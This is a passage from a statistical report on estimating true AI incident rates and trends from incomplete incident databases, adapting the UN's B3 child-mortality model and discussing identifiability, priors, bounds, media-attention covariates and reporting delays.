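The UN still uses B3. *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the database had grown to more than 21,200 observations from over 2,400 series, covering 200 countries. The UN now applies the model to older age groups too. To measure deaths between the ages of 15 and 24, surveys ask women about their brothers and sisters, and the answers tend to miss some deaths. The bias terms correct for this, so in some countries the final curve lies slightly above the survey points.

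According to Paulson and colleagues, the special method for incomplete registers is no longer used. For deaths above the age of five, the UN estimates a register's completeness by comparing it with censuses. It excludes registers that capture less than 80% of deaths and scales up the counts from those that capture between 80% and 95%. No such check works for children under five.

Much of the quality control therefore happens before the model runs, when the UN drops sources with serious errors or omissions. Alexander and Alkema report that such rules removed 16% of the observations on newborn deaths. Paulson and colleagues call the process ad hoc because it often relies on expert opinion and on whether a new series looks inconsistent with earlier ones. They also note that few studies have examined the direction, strength or consistency of recall biases.

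Alkema and New acknowledged that biases varied widely even within one source type, and they wanted outside information to separate reliable series from unreliable ones. They also noted that some DHS series seemed to miss more deaths in the five years before the interview than in earlier years, possibly because a recent birth triggers more questions and a false date avoids them. Those years matter most for current estimates, and a straight-line bias term can't capture such a dip. They thought only working registers in every country would solve the data problems, and in 2014 only about 50 countries had one.

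### The same model for AI incidents

B3's structure can be used for more than child deaths. Susmann, Alexander and Alkema (2021) describe a family of such models in *Temporal models for demographic and global health outcomes in multiple populations*. Each combines a "process model" of how the true value changes with a "data model" of how the observations depart from it.

To adapt B3 to AI incidents, replace countries with categories of incident, such as deepfake fraud or driverless-car crashes, and surveys with databases. For each category, database and month:

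```
records          ~ NegativeBinomial(expected count, k)
log(expected count) = log(exposure) + log(true rate) + bias

log(true rate)   = smooth curve for the category
bias             = level + slope × time
level            ~ Normal(mean for the database, spread for the database)
```

The second line is the logarithm of the product from the start of this report, exposure × true rate × reporting probability. The bias is the logarithm of the reporting probability.

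The first line is new because incident counts are often small, and B3 takes the logarithm of an observed rate, which is undefined when the count is zero. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 driverless-car incidents from the AIID over 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. The negative binomial distribution handles zeros and allows for clustering. If incidents occurred independently with an average of 50 a month, the standard deviation would be about 7. One wave of news coverage can bring in many records at once, so the real variation is larger. A negative binomial with the same average and k = 5 has a standard deviation of about 23.

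This choice has precedents. Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial model with an exposure term for deepfake incidents, and *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used one to correct for classification errors in counts of incidents involving language models.

The bias term needs more changes than the count does. Under B3's usual prior, a source type is probably within about 30% of the truth and is as likely to be too high as too low. A database that records 1% of incidents has a bias of −4.6, about 31 standard deviations from the centre of that prior. An AI version would need a much wider prior, mostly below zero. For incomplete death registers, Paulson and colleagues suggest the neater option of modelling completeness as a share between 0 and 100% that changes gradually over time, and multiplying the expected count by it. This would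 also suit AI databases, except where they count the same event twice. The OECD monitor is prone to double counting because it processes articles in four-day windows and may treat later coverage of an event as a new event, as Mengesha and colleagues explain.

The slope would also have to represent something different. In B3 it describes recall, and late reporting is a fairly close AI counterpart. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between driverless-car incidents and their reports, so counts for the most recent months are too low and will rise. But the coverage of AI databases also changes over calendar time, which B3 doesn't allow for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that the AIID's coverage will rise with public attention but fall as incidents become routine and attract less news, and suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. Company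 figures also rise when a firm invests more in detection, because it finds more violations.

Pooling would draw on less data for AI incidents. The UN can compare more than 200 DHS series, all from one programme with broadly similar methods. A model of AI incidents might have three public databases, each with one series per category. Pooling across categories would mean assuming that the AIID's coverage of deepfake fraud is some guide to its coverage of biased credit scoring, although biased credit scoring, unlike deepfake fraud, rarely makes headlines.

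Each survey interviews its own sample of women, so two surveys that agree provide more evidence than one. But the databases share news sources, so their errors are correlated. If rising press interest makes all three databases grow, a model that treats their errors as independent will attribute much of the growth to the true rate.

The smooth curve may not suit AI either. Child mortality worldwide fell by 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2015 and by 1.5% a year after that, so a curve with bumps 2.5 years apart can usually follow it. For wars and disasters, the UN removes isolated crisis years from the data, fits the curve, and then adds back deaths estimated from other sources. It did this for 92 crises in 56 countries. AI incident rates could jump within weeks of a new model's release, and there is rarely a separate estimate to add back.

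The table compares the main ingredients.

| Ingredient | Child mortality | AI incidents | Is there an AI counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One definition of the event | Death before the age of five | Each database draws the line differently | Partly |
| Exposure | Births, from population estimates | Miles for driverless cars; rough proxies or nothing for most other uses | Rarely |
| Sources that cover the same period | Surveys reach back over the same years | Databases cover the same months | Yes |
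| Complete reference series | Registers in about 50 countries in 2014 | Mandatory crash reports come closest | Almost none |
| Prior knowledge of one source's bias | DHS, about 1% too low | Possible only where a fuller record exists | Almost none |
| Many series of the same type | 218 from the DHS | One per database and category | Weak |
| Separate samples | Each survey interviews different women | Databases share news sources | No |
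| Bias that depends on the age of the data | Recall | Late reporting | Yes |
| Stable average bias | Assumed for each survey type | Press interest and detection keep changing | Doubtful |
| Slow change in the truth | Usually | Can jump after a new release | Doubtful |

When the exposure is unknown, the model has to leave it out, and the smooth curve then describes the number of incidents rather than their rate.

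The missing reference series is a bigger problem, because without one the data can't determine the level of the true rate. When the UN models deaths above the age of five, it currently excludes any register that captures less than 80% of them. The mandatory crash reports might meet that threshold, but the news-based databases almost certainly would not.

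## Can the level of the true rate be recovered when every source under-reports?

The level of the true rate can't be recovered from counts alone. If every source misses an unknown share of incidents, the counts are equally consistent with a few well-reported incidents and many poorly reported ones, and collecting more counts doesn't help.

### Why a count fixes only a product

Suppose that incidents occur independently, so that the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent events. Call its mean M, which is exposure times the true rate. Each incident then enters the source with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the source ends up with exactly y records is a sum over every possible number of incidents z, from y upwards:

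```
P(Y = y) = Σ P(z incidents occur) × P(y of the z enter the source)

         = Σ [e^(−M) M^z / z!] × [z! / (y! (z−y)!)] p^y (1−p)^(z−y)

         = e^(−M) (Mp)^y / y!  ×  Σ [M(1−p)]^(z−y) / (z−y)!

         = e^(−M) (Mp)^y / y!  ×  e^(M(1−p))

         = e^(−Mp) (Mp)^y / y!
```

The last line is another Poisson distribution, with mean M × p. Since M and p appear only as a product, multiplying M by some number c and dividing p by c leaves every probability unchanged. For example, a source averages 200 records with 1,000 expected incidents and 20% reporting, or with 4,000 expected incidents and 5% reporting. The chance of getting any particular count, such as 180, is also the same in both cases, so no statistical test on these counts could tell them apart.

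The only restriction is that p can't exceed 100%, so the true rate can't be lower than the recorded rate, but it has no upper limit. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* that full reporting is always a valid solution unless the analyst adds assumptions.

Using a negative binomial distribution to allow for clustered incidents doesn't help either. If the true counts follow that distribution, the recorded counts do too, with the same dispersion and a mean of M × p (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019, *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*).

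### What several sources add

With several sources, the model gives each one its own bias term, the logarithm of its reporting probability:

```
log(expected count in source s) = log(M) + bias of source s
```

Adding log(c) to log(M) and subtracting it from every bias leaves the expected counts unchanged. The differences between biases and their spread around the average also stay the same, because log(c) cancels. The data can therefore identify the differences and the spread, but not the average bias.

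For example, suppose three databases draw from the same set of incidents and record 100, 40 and 10 of them. Every row of the table fits these counts equally well.

| Incidents that occurred | Largest database records | Middle database records | Smallest database records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 200 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

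The ratio of 10 to 4 to 1 is the same in every row, so we can learn from the counts that the largest database is ten times as complete as the smallest. But we can't tell from them whether the largest holds all the incidents or one in a hundred.

Suppose that for every incident a database could find, nine others leave no public trace. The true rate is then ten times what it would be if those nine had not happened, but every database would contain the same records. Estimating the number of hidden incidents therefore requires assuming that they resemble the visible ones in some way.

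### What happens if the biases average zero

A multilevel model needs an assumption to fix the level of the true rate, and a common choice is to centre the bias terms on zero. This is harmless in an ordinary regression, because the intercept then describes the average group. Here it assumes that the average source is unbiased.

For the three databases, the assumption means that log(M) equals the average of the logarithms of the counts. If we ignore chance variation, the estimate is their geometric mean:

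```
M = (100 × 40 × 10)^(1/3) = 40,000^(1/3) ≈ 34
```

The model estimates 34 incidents, although one database alone holds 100. For this estimate to fit the counts, the largest database would have to record 292% of all incidents, the middle one 117% and the smallest 29%.

The same assumption can work well for surveys, because memory errors can make one survey too low and another too high. If the true rate is 100 and three surveys give 90, 105 and 108, their geometric mean is about 101. With more surveys, the errors tend to cancel. B3, the UN's child mortality model, doesn't rely only on this cancellation, since it also has complete registers.

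Errors in AI incident databases don't cancel in this way. Apart from duplicates and false records, a database can't hold more incidents than occurred, so its bias is either zero or negative. The biases can average zero only if every database is complete, and with counts of 100, 40 and 10, at least two of these aren't.

Adding more sources can make the estimate worse. A fourth database that holds just one of the incidents lowers the geometric mean from 34 to 14, although nothing suggests that fewer incidents occurred. With thirty databases, ten with 100 records, ten with 40 and ten with 10, the estimate is 34 again, but the 90% range is roughly 25 to 46. With three databases, the range would have been wide enough to include 100. Extra sources reduce the uncertainty about how many incidents an average source records, and the model wrongly converts this into certainty about how many incidents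 occurred.

Centring the biases somewhere else only moves the problem:

```
true number = geometric mean of the counts ÷ geometric mean of the reporting probabilities
```

The modeller estimates the true level by dividing about 34, a figure calculated from the counts, by the geometric mean of the reporting probabilities. The counts don't determine that mean, so the modeller has to assume it. If it is 10%, the estimate is 342, and if it is 1%, the estimate is 3,420.

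### What a prior does with 50 reports

A Bayesian model can avoid choosing a single reporting probability by giving p a prior distribution. Suppose one source holds 50 reports. For the expected number of incidents, M, use a prior proportional to 1/M, a common way to express ignorance of a quantity's scale. It gives the range from 10 to 100 the same weight as the range from 100 to 1,000. The posterior is then

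```
posterior of (M, p) ∝ (Mp)^50 e^(−Mp) × (1/M) × prior(p)
```

To get the posterior for p alone, integrate over M:

```
∫ M^49 p^50 e^(−Mp) dM = p^50 × 49! / p^50 = 49!
```

The powers of p cancel, leaving a constant that doesn't involve p. The posterior for the reporting probability is therefore *exactly* the prior. The same thing happens with 5 reports or 5,000. The count does tell us about the product M × p, whose posterior has a mean of 50 whatever the value of p, so

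```
expected number of incidents = 50 × average of 1/p under the prior
```

The usual prior for a probability p is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and the mean of 1/p is (a + b − 1)/(a − 1) if a > 1 and infinite otherwise.

| Prior for the reporting probability | Mean of the prior | Expected incidents, given 50 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(4, 6) | 40% | 150 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 450 |
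| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | Infinite |
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 50% | Infinite |

The average of 450 incidents is higher than the 250 that 50 reports would imply at a reporting probability of 20%, because Beta(2, 8) allows small values of p. At 2%, for example, 50 reports would mean 2,500 incidents, and such cases pull up the average. The median is about 280.

With Beta(1, b), values of p near zero are likely enough to make the average infinite. Software that estimates the average from random draws will print a finite number, but that number tends to rise with more draws. Excluding very small values of p makes the average finite but dependent on the cut-off. If all values of p above the cut-off are equally likely, the expected number is about 233 with a cut-off of 1% and about 461 with a cut-off of 0.01%.

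According to *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024), Moreno and Girón (1998) showed that a uniform prior on p gives an infinite expected number of events when combined with either of two standard "uninformative" priors on the rate. One of those two priors is the 1/M prior used here. Someone who chooses vague priors for everything to avoid influencing the result can therefore end up with no usable estimate.

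A more flexible prior doesn't change what the data contribute. Sarabia and Shahtahmassebi (2015), in *Bayesian Estimation of Incomplete Data Using Conditionally Specified Priors*, developed a family of priors with eleven adjustable parameters, but the data update only three of them. The total count raises two by the same amount, and the number of periods observed raises the third. The data therefore multiply the prior only by a function of M × p. Sarabia and Shahtahmassebi write that a Bayesian model makes it possible to distinguish the rate from the reporting probability, which is true only because the prior already favours some combinations of the two over others.

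### A real case: assaults on US campuses

US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults that students report to them. Bradshaw and Blei used these figures for 1,973 colleges from 2014 to 2019 to estimate how many assaults occurred. Nobody had a complete count for any college, so they based their priors, which they call a "tiebreaker", on a national survey that asks people about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported. The priors were centred on a 22% probability of reporting and 4.1 assaults per 1,000 students a year.

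The model estimated between 2.6 and 2.8 assaults per 1,000 students in each year. Its estimate of the share reported rose from 17% in 2014 to 24% in 2018. The product is roughly half a report per 1,000 students a year, and that is the part the college data support. Twice as many assaults at half the reporting probability would fit the reports about equally well, and the true figures could be close to that if the survey also misses many assaults. (The priors also let a college's reporting probability change much more from year to year than its assault rate, which helps explain why the model attributes the rise in reports to better reporting.)

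Bradshaw and Blei checked what would happen if the survey understated under-reporting. The estimates of the overall number of assaults and the reporting rate were the most sensitive to this change. Comparisons between types of college, such as the much lower reporting probability estimated for junior colleges, were more stable.

They also ran a simulation with known true values. As they added observations, the posterior for the product narrowed towards its true value. The posterior for the reporting probability stopped narrowing at a width set by the prior, and its centre was not necessarily near the true value.

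The table applies the same check to the source with 50 reports a year, using the Beta(2, 8) prior. The figures are 90% ranges.

| Quantity | After 1 year (50 reports) | After 100 years (5,000 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents per year | 39 to 62 | 49 to 51 |
| Reporting probability | 4% to 43% | 4% to 43% |
| True incidents per year | 110 to 1,230 | 117 to 1,220 |

A century of data makes the recorded rate ten times as precise and barely changes the estimate of the true rate.

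### Can the pattern of the counts reveal what is missing?

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals that hide. Royle (2004), in *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts*, proposed a method that seems to get around the proof. Observers visit many sites several times each, over a period short enough that no animals arrive or leave. They don't mark the animals, only count them. The simplest version of the model assumes that the number of animals per site follows a Poisson distribution and that the observer spots each animal with the same probability p on every visit, independently of the others. Then

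```
average count                      = M × p
covariance of two visits' counts   = M × p²
covariance ÷ average               = p
```

The covariance measures how much the two counts rise and fall together from site to site. If observers spot nearly every animal, a site with many animals gives a high count on both visits. If they spot few, each count depends mostly on chance and the two counts hardly agree. The agreement between visits therefore indicates what share of the animals observers miss.

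For AI incidents, each month corresponds to a site and each database to a visit. If two databases each average 20 records a month and their monthly counts have a covariance of 4, the formula gives a reporting probability of 4 ÷ 20 = 20%, and therefore 100 incidents a month.

Now suppose that 1,000 incidents occur each month and 900 of them leave no public trace. Each database independently picks up 20% of the other 100. Every feature of the counts, including the averages and the covariance, is the same as before. The true reporting probability is 2%, but the formula still gives 20%, because it estimates the reporting probability only for incidents that could have been reported. The model reaches a single answer by assuming that every incident has the same chance of being recorded, which we know is false for AI incidents.

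The method also fails if the same influence changes reporting to both databases. Suppose again that 1,000 incidents occur each month, but each has on average a 2% chance of entering each database. If the chance never varies, the covariance is 0.4 and the estimate is correctly 1,000 incidents. If press attention moves the chance for both databases up and down together by about 10% of its average from month to month, the covariance rises to about 4.4 and the estimate falls to 91 incidents. The variance of each database's counts rises only from 20 to 24, which would be hard to notice in a few years of monthly data.

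*On the robustness of N‐mixture models* (Link, Schofield and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when double counting, changes in the population between visits, or changes in the chance of detection violate the models' assumptions. Even small violations could produce large biases, and standard tests of fit were unlikely to reveal the violations. AI incident databases certainly have double counting and changes in detection.

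The estimated number of incidents can also be infinite. If the two databases specialise in different topics, their monthly counts may not rise and fall together. The covariance is then zero or negative, which the model can fit only with a tiny reporting probability and an enormous number of incidents. *Computational Aspects of N-Mixture Models*, a paper on how to fit these models, describes infinite estimates and proposes the covariance as a check for them. Software may hide the problem by stopping at some large number.

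Barker, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data*, conclude that typical count data support estimates of relative abundance, such as whether one site has more animals than another. Estimating the absolute number calls for separate data on the chance of detection. AI incident databases are probably a harder case than animal surveys, because ecologists can send observers back to the same site under similar conditions.

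### Can explanatory variables separate the two?

Another approach uses variables that affect the true rate or the reporting probability. If press attention affects only reporting and the number of users affects only the number of incidents, a model can use variation in the two to estimate their separate effects. Most such models use a logistic curve for the reporting probability, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. With this curve, they can often estimate the level of the true rate even without a reference series.

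The estimated level of the true rate depends on where the curve relating press attention to reporting probability levels off. Suppose a database would record only 10% of incidents even with the greatest possible press attention, because the rest leave no trace. A model that assumes the curve levels off at 100% can fit the counts equally well, with ten times the reporting probability and a tenth of the incidents. Data collected at ordinary levels of attention don't show which limit is right. Some ecologists have argued that explanatory variables can stand in for repeat visits in animal surveys. *Estimates from non-replicated population surveys rely on critical assumptions*, as its title suggests, disputes how far estimates made without repeat visits can be trusted.

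Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2008), in *Identification issues in models for underreported counts*, describe a stranger problem with two of the most popular models. Brennan and colleagues give the algebra for the logistic version. Replace the reporting probability p with 1 − p, multiply the rate by p/(1 − p), and the expected count stays the same. Here is an invented example in which the two accounts fit equally well:

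| | Incidents, low attention | Share recorded | Incidents, high attention | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention raises reporting | 100 | 20% | 100 | 50% |
| Attention goes with more incidents and worse reporting | 25 | 80% | 100 | 50% |

Both accounts predict 20 records when attention is low and 50 when it is high. The second is implausible, but only knowledge from outside the data can rule it out. A modeller can exclude it by assuming either that attention increases reporting or that attention has no effect on the number of incidents. The second assumption is risky for AI, because a new product can attract both press coverage and many new users.

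Even when the variables separate the rate from reporting in theory, the estimates can be very imprecise. Brennan and colleagues simulated data with one variable for the rate and another for reporting. They built the model so that the average reporting probability was one half, which meant the level didn't have to be estimated. With 50 observations, the 95% interval for the effect on reporting included zero however strong the true effect was, so the estimates couldn't reliably show whether the variable raised or lowered the reporting probability.

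### How to see what the data contributed

An analyst can check for these problems by plotting the prior and posterior for each quantity together. If the two curves coincide, the data added no information about that quantity. In the example with 50 reports, the curves for the reporting probability would coincide, while the posterior for the recorded rate would have a sharp peak near 50. Stoner and colleagues include such plots in simulations that test how well their model performs with a mistaken prior.

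In a multilevel model, the plot to check is that of the *average* bias. The biases of individual databases can move a long way from their priors because the data show which databases are more complete. In the example with 100, 40 and 10 records, the data identify only the differences between the three biases, but all three curves might shift and narrow as if the data had identified the biases themselves.

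The curves can differ even when the data are uninformative. If we give every value of M the same prior weight instead of 1/M in the example with 50 reports, the same integration leaves a factor of 1/p, which turns Beta(2, 8) into Beta(1, 8). The mean reporting probability falls from 20% to 11%, and the expected number of incidents becomes infinite. The shift would be the same with 5 reports or 5,000, so it comes from the prior on M rather than the count. That prior puts most of its weight on very large values of M, which gives more weight to low reporting probabilities.

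Two further checks help with this. One is to fit the model to simulated datasets of increasing size and see whether the posterior for the average bias keeps narrowing. The other is to refit the model with a different but equally defensible prior. If the estimate triples when Beta(4, 6) becomes Beta(2, 8), readers need to know that before using either number. A good fit to the recorded counts cannot replace these checks, because every combination of true rate and bias with the same product fits equally well.

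### Bounds instead of a single number

If the data can't identify the level, an analyst can still work out which values are possible. The lower bound needs almost no assumptions, because it is just the number of distinct, genuine incidents across all the databases. For the databases with 100, 40 and 10 records, that is between 100 and 150, depending on how many incidents they share. Allmendinger and colleagues' merged data give a lower bound of 9,001 incidents, if the matching is right and every record describes a real incident.

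An upper bound requires a minimum value for the reporting probability:

```
recorded incidents ≤ true number ≤ recorded incidents ÷ lowest plausible p
```

If the source with 50 reports captures at least 5% of incidents, the true number is between 50 and about 1,000. If it might capture as little as 1%, the upper bound is about 5,000. Chance variation in the count raises these upper bounds slightly. The UN did something similar with incomplete death registers when an outside assessment put their coverage at 80% or more.

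Bounds make the key assumption easier to see and dispute. A reader who thinks 5% is too optimistic can divide by another figure to get a new upper bound. With a posterior from a multilevel model, the reader would have to find the relevant prior, change it and rerun the model.

Comparisons between AI systems also need bounds. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) examine whether more automated systems cause harm more often. They note that incident databases over-represent highly visible events, and recommend bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose system A's recorded rate of harm is three times system B's, and each system's reporting probability is between 20% and 100%. If all of A's incidents are reported but only 20% of B's, A's true rate is 0.6 times B's. If the reverse holds, it is 15 times B's. The data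 therefore don't show which system has the higher true rate, unless there is reason to think their reporting probabilities are similar.

The bounds are more useful for some sources than for others. For driverless cars, Mengesha and colleagues estimated 5.4 recorded crashes per million miles in 2025. If companies reported at least 80% of the crashes the rules cover, the true rate was between 5.4 and about 6.8, which is precise enough for many purposes. For chatbot conversations about self-harm, the OECD monitor held four cases, while the estimate from company data was about 4 million. An upper bound based on the monitor would have reached 4 million only if the analyst had allowed for a reporting probability as low as one in a million.

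## Can the trend be recovered when reporting changes over time?

An analyst can recover the trend in AI incidents if each source's reporting probability stays constant. If the probabilities may all have changed together, the analyst can't tell from the counts alone whether incidents became more common or more likely to be reported.

### Constant biases cancel

Take one source in two years. M is the expected number of incidents in a year and p is the source's reporting probability, which is the same in both years:

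```
expected count in year 2     M2 × p     M2
------------------------  =  ------  =  --
expected count in year 1     M1 × p     M1
```

A constant reporting probability doesn't affect the estimated trend. If a database gains 100 records in one period and 150 in the next, the best estimate is that incidents rose by half, whether the database captures 50% of them or 0.5%. Allowing for chance variation, the 90% range is about 1.2 to 1.9 times as many incidents.

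The trend can also be recovered when each source has a different bias, as long as each bias stays constant. Suppose three databases grow from 100, 40 and 10 records to 150, 60 and 15. We still can't tell how complete any of them is, so we don't know the true number of incidents, but each one gives the same growth estimate of 50%. If they don't share records, combining them narrows the range for the growth factor to about 1.3 to 1.8.

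Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons between two periods are more robust than estimates of absolute numbers, because stable biases cancel out. They require a fixed measurement protocol, meaning that whoever collects the data has to find, count and file incidents in the same way in both periods.

Their estimate for chatbots and self-harm, for example, applies one OpenAI figure, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, to every month of 2024 and 2025. If the correct figure were 0.3%, the number of conversations at risk and the number of harmful ones would both double, but the estimated rate of harmful replies would still fall from 60% to about 33%.

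The errors may not cancel even when both estimates use the same method. This method assumes that other companies' chatbots reply as OpenAI's do. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the 2025 figure depends more heavily on that assumption. If the other chatbots had kept giving harmful replies 60% of the time, the overall rate would still have fallen, but much less, to about 44% in 2025.

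(Mengesha and colleagues' own probability calculation is more cautious than their argument. It draws the errors for the two years independently, so nothing cancels, and it gives a probability of only 59% that use grew while harm per use fell.)

A change in the mix of incidents can also distort the trend, even if the database records each kind of incident at a constant rate. Suppose it always records half of all crashes and 1% of unfair credit decisions. In a year with 100 crashes and 1,000 unfair decisions, it gains 60 records. In a year with 100 crashes and 3,000 unfair decisions, it gains 80. The records rise by a third while the incidents nearly triple. Estimating a separate trend for each category avoids this if the categories are narrow enough.

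### What happens when every source drifts

If each source's bias can change from year to year, we can add a different number to log(M) each year and subtract it from every source's bias for that year without changing the expected counts. The expected counts therefore can't determine either the level of the true rate or its trend. With constant biases, the number had to be the same every year, so only the level was undetermined.

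For example, database A gains 100, 150 and 225 records in three successive years, and database B gains 40, 60 and 90. All three accounts in the table fit these numbers exactly.

| What happened | Incidents each year | Share A records | Share B records |
|---|---|---|---|
| More incidents | 1,000, 1,500, 2,250 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Better reporting | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 10%, 15%, 22.5% | 4%, 6%, 9% |
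| Fewer incidents, much better reporting | 1,000, 750, 500 | 10%, 20%, 45% | 4%, 8%, 18% |

In every row, A is 2.5 times as complete as B each year. That ratio, and any change in it, is all we can learn about reporting from the counts.

A model that gives each source a steady upward or downward drift has the same problem. The data identify how much faster one source drifts than another, but not the average drift. Centring the drifts on zero assumes that reporting, on average, neither improves nor deteriorates.

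### Why extra sources can make the answer worse

A Bayesian model will still produce an estimate of the trend. A common choice is to let the truth and each bias follow a *random walk*, in which every year's value equals the previous year's plus a random step. Suppose the steps in the truth have variance τ², the steps in each bias have variance σ², and all the steps are independent. If we ignore chance variation in the counts, then for S sources

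```
estimated change in truth = τ² / (τ² + σ²/S) × average change across the sources
```

with all changes on the log scale. The term σ²/S is the variance of the *average* drift. It shrinks as S grows because independent drifts tend to cancel, some sources getting better while others get worse. If the two variances are equal, the fraction becomes S/(S + 1). The model then attributes 75% of a shared movement to the truth with three sources, and 91% with ten.

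Suppose the number of incidents doesn't change, but growing press interest raises every source's count by 50%. The table shows the model's estimates if both kinds of step have a standard deviation of 0.3, which means a typical yearly change of about a third.

| Sources | Share of the movement attributed to the truth | Estimated change in incidents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +22% | −14% to +74% |
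| 3 | 75% | +36% | +6% to +73% |
| 10 | 91% | +45% | +25% to +68% |

The true trend is zero. The estimated range includes zero with one source, narrowly excludes it with three, and excludes it by a wide margin with ten. Each added source seems to be independent evidence of a rise, but all of them are responding to the same press interest.

The problem may be worse in practice, because a model usually estimates the variances too, and sources that rise and fall together make their separate drifts look small. If the model estimated that the steps in each bias were a third as large as the steps in the truth, it would attribute 96% of a shared movement to the truth with just three sources.

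Bias terms work well when only one source's reporting changes. If only one of three databases grows by 50%, perhaps because its owner changed the software, the model with equal variances estimates that incidents rose by about 11%. Extra sources help in this case, since with ten databases the estimate falls to about 4%.

The obvious fix is to add a term for reporting drift that all the sources share. If the model assumes that this drift varies as much from year to year as the true rate does, ten sources whose reports all grow by 50% give an estimated true rise of 21%, with a range from −15% to +73%. That is about as uncertain as the estimate from a single source, which seems right. But the split between true change and shared drift depends entirely on the modeller's assumption about their relative sizes. The data determine only the total of the two, and adding more sources or years doesn't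 help separate them.

A modeller could try to use timing to separate changes in the true incident rate from changes in reporting, for instance by assuming that the true rate changes slowly and that any sudden jump is a change in reporting. For AI, this could misjudge both, because harm can jump after a new release while press interest grows steadily for years.

### Bounds on the trend

As with the level, an analyst can report the range of trends that the counts allow:

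```
change in incidents = change in records ÷ change in reporting probability
```

Suppose reports rise from 100 one year to 150 the next. If the reporting probability could lie anywhere from 1% to 10% in each year, it could have grown tenfold or shrunk to a tenth. The number of incidents then changed by a factor between 0.15 and 15, a range too wide to be useful. If the reporting probability at most doubled or halved, the factor is between 0.75 and 3, so incidents could still have either risen or fallen.

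These factors measure the change in the number of incidents. Dividing them by the change in exposure gives the change in the rate. If use doubled over the same period, the second range becomes 0.375 to 1.5.

It often helps to ask how much reporting would have to change to reverse the conclusion. In the example, incidents rose unless reporting improved by 50% or more. The AIID went from fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025, so incidents of the kinds it covers became more common unless its reporting probability rose at least 3.6-fold. That is a large increase for three years, but it is possible because AI went from a specialist subject to daily news over roughly the same period.

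*Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a larger test in its appendix, which averages four incident series (AIID entries, OpenAI disclosures, Anthropic disclosures, and lawsuits) into an index and compares it with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Dropping any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

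Dropping series shows that no single source drives the result, but it can't detect a drift that they share. The report itself suspects that under-reporting is growing, which would make the true fall smaller. If reporting halved, incidents per unit of use still fell by about 60%. Reporting would have to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level to cancel the fall completely. (The index also counts blocked attempts and banned accounts, so "reporting probability" fits it only loosely.)

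If reporting can grow by up to a quarter each year, it can triple in five years. Informative bounds on long-term trends therefore require either strong assumptions or very large changes in the counts.

### Correcting for media attention

If press interest causes much of the shared drift, an analyst might measure it and remove its effect. The usual method is to add a measure of attention, such as the number of internet searches for a topic, to the model as a *covariate*, or explanatory variable. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfake incidents. The model estimates how much counts tend to rise when attention rises, and the analyst subtracts that increase.

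Growing use can increase both attention and harm. Suppose a chatbot's users, incidents, and name searches all double. The database still records the same share of incidents, so its count doubles. A model without a good measure of use can attribute the whole increase to attention, making the "corrected" series flat even though incidents doubled. Harm can also increase attention directly, since people search for a product after it fails badly.

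The counts can't show whether attention changes the true rate of incidents or the probability that an incident is reported. The model adds the logs of these two quantities, so attention can have the same effect on the expected count through either one. A logistic curve for the reporting probability separates the two explanations only where the curve starts to level off. Doubling the odds of a report raises a probability of 40% to 57%, but raises a probability of 1% to 1.98%, which is almost exactly double. For a database that records a very small share of incidents, the two explanations therefore give practically identical expected counts.

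Stoner and colleagues tested what happens when a modeller assigns covariates to the wrong process. They simulated 100 counts, with one covariate that affected the number of events and another that affected reporting. The model predicted the true counts very well when both covariates were assigned correctly, but did worse than a model with no covariates when the two were swapped. They suggest leaving a covariate out if there is substantial doubt about which process it affects.

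In their application to tuberculosis in Brazil, the choice was fairly easy because unemployment plausibly affects how many people fall ill, while the speed of treatment indicates how well a local surveillance programme works. Their simulations also suggest that an imperfect measure of reporting is still useful, as long as it is related to reporting.

For AI incidents, the effort put into a database may be a better covariate than public attention. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. If a few of the busiest stopped, the count could fall even if AI systems hadn't changed. The number of active contributors is an imperfect measure of effort, because a wave of serious incidents could attract new contributors.

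Attention and harm can move in opposite directions. After the driverless-car company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, Abraham and colleagues found slightly more activity in the AIID series, while Cruise's official collision reports dropped to near zero.

### Correcting for late reports

Delay is the easier problem, because a source's own history shows how long its records take to arrive. The basic correction is

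```
estimated final count = records so far ÷ share that usually arrives by this age
```

Here is an invented example:

| Month of incident | Records so far | Share that usually arrives by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months ago | 84 | 80% | 105 |
| Last month | 45 | 50% | 90 |
| This month | 20 | 20% | 100 |

The corrected counts are roughly level, even though the raw counts fall sharply. The newest estimate is the least certain because the correction multiplies the chance variation in those 20 records by five.

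*Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner and Economou, 2019) applied a fuller version to dengue fever in Rio de Janeiro, treating a week's count as final after six months. The model estimated totals for the 26 most recent weeks from the pattern of reporting delays in the 88 weeks that were already complete.

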